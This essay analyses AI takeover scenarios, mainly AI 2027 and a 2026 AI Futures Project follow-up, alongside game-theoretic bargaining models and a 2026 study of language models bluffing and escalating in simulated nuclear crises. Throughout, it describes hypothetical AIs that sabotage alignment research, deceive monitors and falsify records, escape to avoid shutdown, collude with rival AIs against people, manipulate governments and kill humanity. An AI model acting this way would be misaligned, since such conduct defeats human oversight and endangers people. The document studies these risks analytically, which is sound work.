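In the scenario, the fictional American company OpenBrain competes with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each AI to help build the next. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, close to Epoch AI's average lag for real Chinese models. The Chinese government brings the country's best researchers into one project and, early in 2027, steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By October DeepCent is only two months behind.

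OpenBrain now has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to it. Agent-3, an older model that monitors it, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

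OpenBrain's researchers suspect its AI, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The strongest argument for continuing to use the AI is that DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind. Without such a close rival, OpenBrain would have much less reason to continue. DeepCent therefore affects the outcome before it has a superhuman AI of its own.

### The race ending

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose overriding aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese leader, who now fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The Chinese offer is the only serious attempt to stop the transition in this ending, and it comes from a human government rather than its AI.

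Agent-5 soon advises most senior American officials. It could plausibly launch a coup by the end of 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off. It waits, because a few years' delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach in space by only a tiny fraction.

In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is slightly superhuman. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have somewhat different goals, so they aren't natural allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against people.

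In public the rivalry seems to get worse. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and promises weapons that can resist anything China produces. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let AIs into their armed forces and create special economic zones, where AIs direct the factories without the usual regulations. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Each AI gets an army because the other AI's country is arming. An outsider could take the arms race as proof that both AIs are loyal to their own governments.

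In 2029 the AIs propose that both countries stop arming and replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch the United States replace the chips that run Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. The monitors can confirm that Consensus-1 has replaced the old AIs, but they can't check its goals, which actually combine those of the two misaligned AIs.

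At first, life gets much better. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends and people without work receive a luxurious income. Consensus-1 waits because its success becomes more certain as it gains power. In early 2030 its factories spread into the areas where people live, and it begins to see people as an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

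DeepCent-2 doesn't prevent any of this. It wins a share of the future for its own goals, which matters a great deal to the two AIs but doesn't help people. The rivalry speeds up the takeover, because American commanders hand their weapons over to an AI out of fear of China.

DeepCent-2 also knew that Agent-5 was misaligned, and revealing this might have saved people. But exposing Agent-5 would have been risky for DeepCent-2, because both governments would have learned how a misaligned AI behaves, and the Chinese government might then have looked more closely at its own AI. American officials would also have had good reason to distrust a warning from a Chinese AI.

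### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 communicate, and researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict each other, which helps the researchers find out what Agent-4 was hiding. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, an AI that reasons in English so that people can read its thoughts.

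OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, because Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20 times, while Agent-4 could speed it up 70 times. The President responds by merging the main American AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times as much as DeepCent has. By April 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, although its researchers can't be sure that it is aligned. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but is afraid to fall further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that seems promising but doesn't work.

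In AI 2027, China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Both governments have worked on ways to verify an agreement, but they do nothing because neither fully trusts these methods or wants to look weak. In February the AI Safer-3 sets out the President's options, including a compromise with China. He decides to try to win outright because he thinks he can probably still make a deal before a war turns nuclear. American cyberattacks, and the defences China needs against them, are already slowing DeepCent by 40%. The leader does more of the damage here, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a follower would sabotage the leader.

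By June, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese government this and offer to prove it if they can examine DeepCent-2's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 effectively controls the security of the data centres where the tests take place, so passing is weak evidence that it is aligned. The American warning is true, but the Chinese have no reason to believe it, because the Americans might say the same about a loyal AI.

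### What each AI had to bargain with

In July, without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China, wording the admission so that it could later deny it. It wants to accumulate power, compute and certain kinds of information, and to pursue research tasks forever. It asks what Safer-4 will offer.

Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, but a war would still be damaging. DeepCent-2 could make a war worse or help to avoid it, and the Chinese government trusts it. It also wants very little on Earth. In the deal described in *AI 2027*, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and can do almost anything it likes on Earth, while DeepCent-2 gets the rest of the resources in space. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the United States replace the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent of those resources.

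The deal is easy to reach because Earth matters enormously to people and hardly at all to DeepCent-2. But an aligned AI has a disadvantage in such a negotiation, because a rival that is indifferent to human deaths can use the aligned AI's concern for people to demand a larger share. Suppose the prize is worth 100, Safer-4 would win a war 80% of the time, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. By Fearon's formula, Safer-4's share could lie anywhere between 75 and 85. If Safer-4 also counts the people who would die as a loss of 30, it should accept as little as 45, while the most DeepCent-2 would concede stays at 85.

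The AIs don't trust each other, so they again design a Consensus-1, which this time must put enforcing a treaty ahead of any later order. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries start replacing their old chips at the same pace. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about a public version of the treaty, which seems to give both countries nearly everything they want.

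Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate the protection with an example in which one side breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete. That side has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as everything its rival has. If both sides start with 100 units of compute, and compute decides the war, the side that broke the treaty has 70 units against 130.

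The arithmetic is less reassuring when one side is much stronger. If the United States has 500 units and China has 100, the United States would still have 350 against 250 at the same point. It could gain by cheating until it had replaced 40% of its chips, when each side would have 300. China has to take the greater risk in the early months, although replacing the most important chips first would shorten the dangerous period.

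### What happened to the people

The treaty is hugely popular in both countries. Over the next few years, robots become common, scientists cure many diseases and poverty disappears, even in poor countries. But inequality grows sharply, and governments use superintelligent surveillance, mostly against real crime. Around 2030, protests for democracy spread in China. The government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup supported by drones leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

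Most people in China are probably better off than they would have been after a nuclear war or under a misaligned AI. But two AIs decided China's future in secret, and DeepCent-2 would have accepted almost any American plan for it. The population's safety therefore depended on what Safer-4 and the people behind it wanted. If the White House had wanted a puppet dictatorship in China, the bargain would not have prevented it.

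Americans face a less visible danger from the committee that oversees Safer-4, which has enough power to end democracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either hand that power back or keep it permanently.

DeepCent-2's resistance therefore changes the terms of the American transition without stopping it. In the deal, DeepCent-2 gets a share of space that nobody alive in 2030 would miss. Someone who also cares about the people who might later live around other stars could consider this an enormous loss. For example, if DeepCent-2 got a fifth of the resources, and the number of future people depended on resources, a fifth of those people might never exist. Even then, the deal would be better than a war with more than a one-in-five chance of losing everything.

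### The case for an alliance

The race ending depends on two misaligned AIs preferring a deal with each other to a deal with people. If that assumption is wrong, people might be able to play them off against each other, for example by rewarding one AI for reporting the other. Thane Ruthenis argues against this hope in *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*.

One of his arguments is that superintelligences would think alike, because there are only so many ways to reason well. Each could then predict the others without communicating, much as two criminals who know each other well could invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms. An AI that decided to conspire and share the gains honestly would know that the others had decided the same. People couldn't take part, because they reason too differently for the AIs to predict them and couldn't predict the AIs either.

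This requires a lot of similarity. In the slowdown ending, isolated copies of the same model all think of the same simple excuse, that their research is too complicated to explain, but their stories conflict when researchers ask about the details. This fictional example illustrates a real difficulty, since an American and a Chinese AI would have less in common than two copies of Agent-4, and a secret plan against humanity has many details. Even perfect prediction only helps if both sides gain by cooperating, unlike in chess, where only one player can win.

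Ruthenis also expects AIs to solve the alignment problem for themselves, which would let them build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs. People couldn't join this agreement, because they can't check whether an AI has their values. If they could, they would have built an aligned AI already. The AIs could teach people how to check, but would then have to share the universe with one more party.

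But the AIs might have to give up very little to include people in a settlement. Misaligned AIs may care mostly about resources in space, and in the slowdown ending DeepCent-2 gives up Earth in return for almost nothing. In the race ending, neither AI asks for Earth on people's behalf. One strong AI that really cared about people could therefore make a big difference, even if it couldn't defeat the others.

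Ruthenis thinks these technical arguments are probably right but unnecessary. He argues that the powerful often hate each other and still exploit the weak together, because they communicate faster and more often with each other than with the weak. He tells the story of a tribesman who offers to help one of two colonising nations against the other. The nations meet each other far more often than they meet him. The nation he approached hints at his offer in talks with its rival, the offer becomes an open secret, and the rival finally makes that nation a better one. The two nations divide the territory between them at his tribe's expense.

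In a less one-sided case from history, Britain and France both recruited Native American allies when they fought over North America in the 1750s, and those allies had real influence during the war. But when the two empires made peace in 1763, France gave up land where its allies lived and did not consult them. People might likewise be useful to rival AIs for as long as the rivalry lasts.

Lawyers are a better counterexample. Prosecutors and defence lawyers meet constantly and understand each other much better than their clients understand either of them, yet they don't usually conspire against the people they represent. A client can hire someone else, and a court can punish a lawyer who betrays a client. So Ruthenis's conclusion holds only if the AIs can communicate and the weaker side can't punish or replace the ones that serve it. In the race ending, people have lost that power in 2029,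 but they still had it in the autumn of 2027.

### The case for a fight

Another argument is that misaligned AIs would have to fight each other. If one AI's goal is to turn the whole universe into laboratories and another's is to turn it into factories, they can't both succeed. Even a new version of the same AI could be an enemy if its developers had changed its goals.

Waiting would also become riskier for an AI as new AIs appeared. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now. In a year it would have a 40% chance of defeating humanity, but it would then have to compete with three equally strong AIs for control. Its chance of taking over next year is a quarter of 40%, or 10%, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it expects more than three rivals, it has a better chance by attacking now, even though it will probably fail. People might then see several failed attacks before a successful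 one, and the failures would be valuable warnings.

AIs could also hold each other back even if none of them were loyal to people. Whenever one came close to taking over, the others would have a reason to help people stop it. An AI might also try to earn more trust by exposing a rival's plans. DeepCent-2 could have done either in the race ending, but AI 2027 assumes that it would prefer a deal.

This argument's weak point is its claim that different goals make war unavoidable. By Fearon's reasoning, an AI that wants laboratories and one that wants factories could divide the available matter between them, unless something such as a commitment problem prevented a deal.

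An alliance needs AIs that can build a trustworthy joint successor, or bind themselves in some other way, before one becomes strong enough to do without the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect such commitments to be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligence, since an AI that can make its successor obey a company's rules can also make it obey a treaty. In the race ending, the AIs can align a successor to their own goals, although people still haven't learned to align AIs.

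Even so, the race ending doesn't address a serious risk that Agent-5 could deceive DeepCent-2 by hiding its own goals in Consensus-1. Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2 in early 2028, and Agent-4 had already hidden its own goals in a successor that people thought they were supervising. If DeepCent-2 feared this, it would have a reason to fight, or to warn people while it still could. If it was fooled, Consensus-1 would serve Agent-5 alone, and people would probably still die.

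People can probably benefit most from rivalry between misaligned AIs early on, when the AIs can't yet read each other's weights and people can still switch them off. An AI at that stage needs human help and has little reason to trust another AI. Ruthenis's argument fits superintelligences that can rewrite themselves and inspect one another much better. Nobody knows how long the early period would last, but in AI 2027's race ending it is over within months.

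Both arguments also assume that all the AIs are misaligned. If some are at least partly aligned, they might side with people, which would give the misaligned ones a stronger reason to unite against a common enemy. The AI Futures Project published a scenario about such a contest in January 2026.

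## A 2026 scenario in which a coalition of AIs confronts an aligned one

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AIs join forces against an aligned American one. They have little chance of taking over the world, but they could kill a great many people in the attempt. The aligned AI therefore accepts a treaty that delays the transition by about a year and gives its rivals three quarters of space.

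### What changes from AI 2027

The new scenario keeps AI 2027's dates but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain no longer dominates American AI, because two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind it. Agent-4, which lets people shut it down in AI 2027's slowdown ending, now resists. In his comments on the new scenario, Kokotajlo admits the earlier version was flawed, because a real Agent-4 would probably have found some way to fight.

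Some smaller changes also affect the outcome. Alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AIs do more to manipulate people. The scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, which helps explain why one company succeeds in aligning its AI.

With more competitors, the companies are more reluctant to slow down, but they also release powerful AIs sooner, because each needs revenue and investment. The author thinks early releases probably help, since people find out what the AIs can do while there is still time to react. In the scenario, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medicine. The AI removes a safety check to make the program faster, although it knows this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. Protests follow, Congress pays for more safety research,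 and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute it uses for safety from 4% to 9%.

Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one AI is aligned and that at least one isn't. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance of aligning its AI, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 87.5%, and the chance of a mixture, as in this scenario, would be 75%.

### How the coalition forms

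OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their AIs reason in a form that people can't read, which makes the AIs more capable. Elaris waits to do the same until it can use NeuroMorph's methods for studying an AI's internal workings. Its next model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned, but Elaris has fallen behind.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which expects its developers to discover its real goals and plans to escape. It could copy itself to outside computers, but it would then have little compute and no allies. It decides to let Chinese hackers steal its weights instead. The hackers don't know it has helped them, and OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft.

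China's leading AI, Deep-1, already runs most of its company's research and is also misaligned. It examines a few copies of Agent-4, talks to them without its developers' knowledge, and agrees to cooperate. The two AIs combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation, in which each AI depends on the other. Agent-4 contributes better algorithms, while Deep-1 contributes compute and the Chinese government's trust. The improved Deep-1 becomes Deep-2.

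Both AIs would like to cooperate for as long as it helps and then seize power alone. They keep their bargain because neither becomes strong enough to do that. This arrangement is much simpler than a joint successor, and it could fail as soon as one of them got far enough ahead. But it needs much less trust, so it seems more plausible for AIs that have only just met.

As in AI 2027, the researchers' suspicions about Agent-4 leak. Elaris and NeuroMorph then merge, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human experts find the results ambiguous but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

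The Chinese experts rely on Deep-1 to interpret the published results, so they lean towards the opposite conclusion. They suspect that the Americans called Agent-4 misaligned because it wouldn't support American dominance. They still freeze their copies as a precaution, but by then Agent-4 has escaped to computers elsewhere.

### Two blocs

Agent-4 now needs compute, which governments have. In November it makes its weights public and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American ambitions. It warns that the United States will have a superintelligence within a year and that other countries will become permanent dependants. It offers to help them pressure the United States to stop if they run it in their own data centres, and says they can switch it off whenever they like.

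The leaders who accept Agent-4's offer are wrong about Agent-4 but right to fear American dominance. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow authoritarian governments, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

The American government responds by threatening to expel the diplomats of any country that runs Agent-4 and to restrict trade with that country. Countries that refuse Agent-4 and let inspectors check their large data centres can share 15% of America's AI compute and use a powerful version of Elara-3. America's closest allies also get votes on some of the most important decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

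These allies and some other countries quickly accept. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. The offer would leave them dependent on the United States, which doesn't promise access to later, better models, while a country with Agent-4's weights can run them without anyone's permission.

Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists, which makes it more useful to the governments that host it, because they use it to fight crime and protect their computer networks. As fear of war grows, some governments let it control missiles and drones, and it breaks into the military software of others. Deep-2 gains similar power over China's weapons, although neither AI can get into any country's nuclear command system. Both AIs also begin preparing biological weapons.

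At this point, the two AIs estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on getting people to fight each other. Waiting would make their position worse, because the President has moved most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, where over 300,000 copies of an AI researcher are improving Elara-3. The coalition would soon face a far more capable opponent.

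### The strike and the deal

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack self-defence against the American intelligence explosion, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. Critics of deterrence by sabotage fear this kind of escalation, but here two AIs are encouraging it for their own purposes.

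The American government is tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 advises against this, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 influence many of the other side's decisions and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. This restraint matters because the coalition's best chance of a takeover was a world war that would have left people unable to defend themselves.

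Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly. They care little about Earth and offer to leave it alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 the other 25%, which it will look after for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts.

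They will enforce the deal with a new version of Consensus-1, the treaty-keeping AI from AI 2027. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House. The other two AIs tell their governments only about the public part, an arms control treaty for AI, so almost nobody outside the top of the American government knows that three AIs have divided up space.

### Why a weak coalition gets so much

The coalition would probably lose a war against Elara-3, yet it gets three quarters of space and Elara-3 gets one quarter. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 cares about the people who would die and is averse to risk, so it prefers a guaranteed quarter to a war in which it might lose everything. The coalition cares much less about deaths or risk. Its members expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they value control of whole galaxies enough to accept a small chance of success.

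Fearon's bargaining arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much Elara-3 must dislike war to accept a quarter of space. Suppose all of space is worth 100 and Elara-3 keeps all of it if the takeover fails. Its 90% chance of this is worth 90 before counting any harm. It should accept 25 only if it counts the deaths and destruction of a war as a loss of at least 65. If it cared only about the risk of losing space, and not about the harm of war, it would have to consider a guaranteed quarter at least nine tenths as good as the whole.

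Either could be reasonable for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. As with DeepCent-2's share in AI 2027, the loss looks much larger to anyone who also cares about future people.

But these reasons explain only why Elara-3 might give up as much as 75. To the coalition, a 10% chance of everything is worth 10, or less if the war does damage it cares about. Any share above 10 would be better than fighting, so Elara-3 could have offered 40 and left people with 60. The coalition's chances had probably fallen below 10% by the time it proposed a deal, because the United States had refused to escalate. The scenario doesn't explain how the AIs agreed on their split. Perhaps Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargained better, or committed to a high demand first, but a different negotiation could have left people with much more.

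### What the deal costs people

Consensus-1 can enforce the treaty only if it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and the factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run nothing but Consensus-1. Until then, each side has to make sure that the other isn't training a stronger AI, and the methods for doing so have to be simple enough for inspectors to check in person.

At the start of 2028, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can use those chips for training. Intelligence agencies search for secret data centres and try to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total. The United States also has to watch laboratories closely in case Agent-4 is still making biological weapons.

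Ordinary services had used only 13% of AI compute, because the companies kept most of it for themselves, much of it for research. The remaining 10% can therefore cover about three quarters of the earlier demand. But many businesses had already replaced staff with AI, so the shortage still causes an economic crisis, and some people fear a complete collapse. The surveillance is stifling, though people put up with it.

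New devices that check what servers are doing let data centres reopen gradually, and the first treaty chips arrive in spring. By the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI research. Robots, fusion power and a guaranteed income for everyone follow from 2029 onwards.

The coalition delays the transition by about a year rather than blocking it, and permanently reduces what people get from it. The delay also puts a limit on how fast AI improves, which the companies had failed to agree on.

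The outcome depends on Elara-3 being aligned. The Americans were increasingly confident that it was, but they couldn't be certain. If it had been misaligned, the same three AIs could have held the same secret talks without any of them caring about people.

### How much weight the ending can bear

The author warns that the deal could have collapsed. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then have tried to take over, and a world war would have followed. He finds both outcomes plausible and can't say which is more likely. He chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model.

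Kokotajlo finds the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes it seriously because similar things happen often in his group's tabletop exercises. He can also imagine the United States refusing to negotiate and simply winning.

The resemblance to AI 2027's slowdown ending is weak evidence too. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both had problems. He then borrowed the idea from AI 2027. He was surprised by how similar the endings turned out to be, and he isn't sure whether the similarity reflects something about the world or just the limits of his imagination.

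One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's site pointed out that the deal requires Agent-4 and Deep-2 to prove how dangerous they are while hiding the weapons that make them dangerous. The AIs might solve this with the kind of conditional disclosure that Clifton describes, but they have had only weeks to build trust. The same reader asked why other governments would sign a treaty without knowing how it would work, and why they wouldn't be suspicious when the United States gave up its lead. The AI Futures Project answers that these governments don't understand how much the treaty covers, and that the main alternative is war.

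Another reader thought the scenario neglected the fight over chips, since a losing country might destroy the factories that make them. That could be a serious problem for this ending, because the treaty can't work without a year's production of new chips.

A third doubted that the American government would destroy an AI as powerful as Agent-4 when it could secretly keep the weights for cyberattacks. If it kept them, it would be running the AI it was warning everyone else about. A commenter also doubted that the public would react so strongly to four deaths in a hospital, and guessed that it might take about 10,000. Without that early reaction, Elaris might not have had the political support it needed.

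The treaty also needs equipment for checking data centres to be nearly ready when the crisis comes. The treaty works in the scenario because people had invested in this equipment beforehand. Writing the story made the author think such preparation mattered more than he had realised.

### Can an aligned AI copy its rivals?

Some researchers are more hopeful about aligned AIs than this ending suggests. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the idea that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence they can use later for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a proof that, in certain board games, the first player can always do at least as well as the second by borrowing the second player's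 strategy.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and an aligned AI that copies what the misaligned AI does. Each group should do at least as well as the misaligned AI, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence. If this reasoning holds, a misaligned AI that appears in a mostly aligned world is a modest problem, and people don't need a decisive strategic advantage to be safe from it.

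In the scenario, the United States has more compute for training AIs than the rest of the world combined, yet people keep only a quarter of space. Christiano presented the idea as an assumption and listed ways it could fail. Several of them help explain this result.

The most basic exception is when people can't build AIs that are both capable and aligned, because then they have no AI that can copy a misaligned AI's strategy on their behalf. Elaris has this problem for much of 2027, since its safer way of building AIs also makes them slower.

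Threats are another exception. A misaligned AI can threaten to kill people, who are fragile and can't back themselves up. People may have no equivalent threat, because copies of the AI might survive in many places and it might not value any particular one. In the scenario, Elara-3 could threaten to destroy every data centre that runs Agent-4, but this might not deter Agent-4, which has already accepted a 90% chance of failure.

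People may also care less than an AI about the distant future and use more of their resources now. Christiano thought this might give a misaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards. If people had 99% of the resources, they could spend half of them on their own lives and still have about 98% of what remained. If they had started with the same amount as the AI, spending half would leave them with a third.

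The AI safety writer Wei Dai objected, in a comment on Christiano's post, that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that an AI can defer to people and compete at the same time. An AI that defers to its owners' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without asking anyone. People also may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve their AI copying it.

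Christiano replied that people wouldn't have to approve every detail. An owner might tell an AI to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and leave the AI to work out how, so it could use strategies that no person could have designed. That seems reasonable for running a business, but less comfortable in a crisis like the one in December 2027. An AI with broad instructions to protect American influence could reasonably conclude that it should strike first, and people would probably want to make that decision themselves.

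Dai also suggested that speed could matter so much that a side that copies its rival's strategy does so too late. If both sides are racing to commit to a demand, for example, the side that copies its rival's demand an hour later starts a war.

During the discussion, Christiano said his list of failures should probably also include people giving their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Agent-4 recovers this way after its shutdown. It has almost no compute of its own in early November, but more than a dozen governments then choose to run it.

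### What each side can do that the other can't

The AI Futures Project gives aligned AIs two advantages of their own. One is that they don't need to lie about their goals. Elara-3 only has to let people inspect it, while Agent-4 must keep a false story consistent through hundreds of tests. Agent-4 weakens this advantage by making the evidence ambiguous, but it still looks bad enough to get shut down in the United States.

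The other is human help. Once Americans believe Elara-3, they give it most of OpenBrain's compute, and it catches up with two AIs that were ahead of it. Its advice also improves the government's decisions, whereas leaders who rely on Agent-4 or Deep-2 gradually start acting against their own interests. But this help depends on people identifying the right AI, and much of the world gets this wrong.

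Misaligned AIs benefit wherever causing harm is easier than preventing it. Agent-4 can look for the weakest point among computer networks, public health and public opinion, while Elara-3 has to protect all of them. Misaligned AIs can also act without permission. Elara-3 would never help criminals in order to sell protection against them, and even if it considered this, it would probably have to ask Elaris or the government first.

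The advantages of truth and human support build slowly, as tests continue and governments move compute, while an attack can begin as soon as someone is ready. The AI Futures Project thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have succeeded if Elara-3 hadn't been about to overtake them.

### When a late attacker can win

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model can show how much a head start is worth to an aligned AI. Besides a leader that attacks, they consider one that defends itself against an attack by the follower. The takeoff time cancels out again, so with attack time *A*, lag *L* and defence time *D*, the late attack succeeds if

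*A* + *L* < *D*.

Suppose an attack takes two months to prepare, a defence takes nine, and the follower is four months behind the leader. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the follower's attack is ready after six months, three months before the leader's defence, so the follower wins. The result reverses at a lag of seven months. With a lag of eight, for example, the attack would be ready after ten months, one month too late.

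A lead therefore protects a defender only if it is long compared with the time needed to build defences. The median lead in Epoch AI's record is seven weeks. If an attack takes two months, a leader that far ahead would have a little over three and a half months to finish its defence. New software might be ready by then, but protecting a whole population against a new disease could take much longer.

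In this example, a leader willing to attack would face little danger, because its attack would be ready after two months. An aligned AI might need permission first, and could spend months trying to persuade people or looking for a peaceful solution. It can do this without falling behind for as long as its lead lasts. If its rival is four months behind, the rival's attack will be ready after six months. A leader that waits five months before preparing its own attack will be ready after seven.

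Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a follower to hesitate before attacking, because the leader might strike while the follower has no defences. But they have ruthless, power-seeking AIs in mind. A follower has less reason to hesitate if it knows its opponent is reluctant to kill anyone, so an aligned AI's good character can make an attack on it more likely. They also find that AIs are more inclined to defend themselves when they don't know which of them is ahead. An aligned AI might therefore be safer keeping its exact position secret than announcing a lead it doesn't intend to use.

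It could also shorten the defence time by devoting more resources to defence. Suppose a computer network has 100 equally likely weaknesses and the attacker finds one. If the defender repairs one, there is a 99% chance that the weakness the attacker found is still open. If the defender repairs 90, the chance falls to 10%. Research that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite also suggests that small budgets favour attackers, while large ones may favour defenders. This should help whichever side has more compute. In the example with a four-month lag, cutting the defence time from nine months to five would stop the attack.

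In the model, an attack either wins completely or fails, which leaves out the coalition's main source of power in the scenario. An attack that comes too late to take over the world can still kill millions of people. Suppose the leader can make a takeover impossible in five months but needs nine to protect the population. A rival whose attack is ready after six months can't win, but it can threaten a massacre for the next three. Elara-3 might give up most of the universe to prevent that massacre, whereas an AI indifferent to people could ignore the threat.

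## How present AI systems behave as opponents and as allies

In both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, AIs from rival countries make a secret deal. The models of 2026 are much weaker than those AIs, but there is now some evidence of how they behave as opponents and as allies. In an experiment published in February 2026, models from three companies faced each other in simulated nuclear crises. In July, hundreds of AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long computer tasks on their own) worked together to attack the company Hugging Face, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

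### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely based the two fictional countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader who took more risks.

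On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action, which it actually took. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw what the other had announced and done only afterwards. A record of the last five turns helped a model judge whether to believe the next signal.

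The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action for aggressiveness, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately.

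The simulation also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a warning, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only that model learned that the change was an accident, so its opponent could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

### What a deadline changed

In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win. The win–loss records below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

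| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | All games | Actions that matched the public signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 50% |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built trust. Once it moved to nuclear options, it mostly went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted. Gemini was unpredictable at every level. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was honest and restrained, so its opponents learned they could safely pressure it. It lost these games even though it had the stronger nuclear forces.

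GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it was about to run out of time. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns, often taking milder action than it had announced. Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but on turn 19 of 20 GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war.

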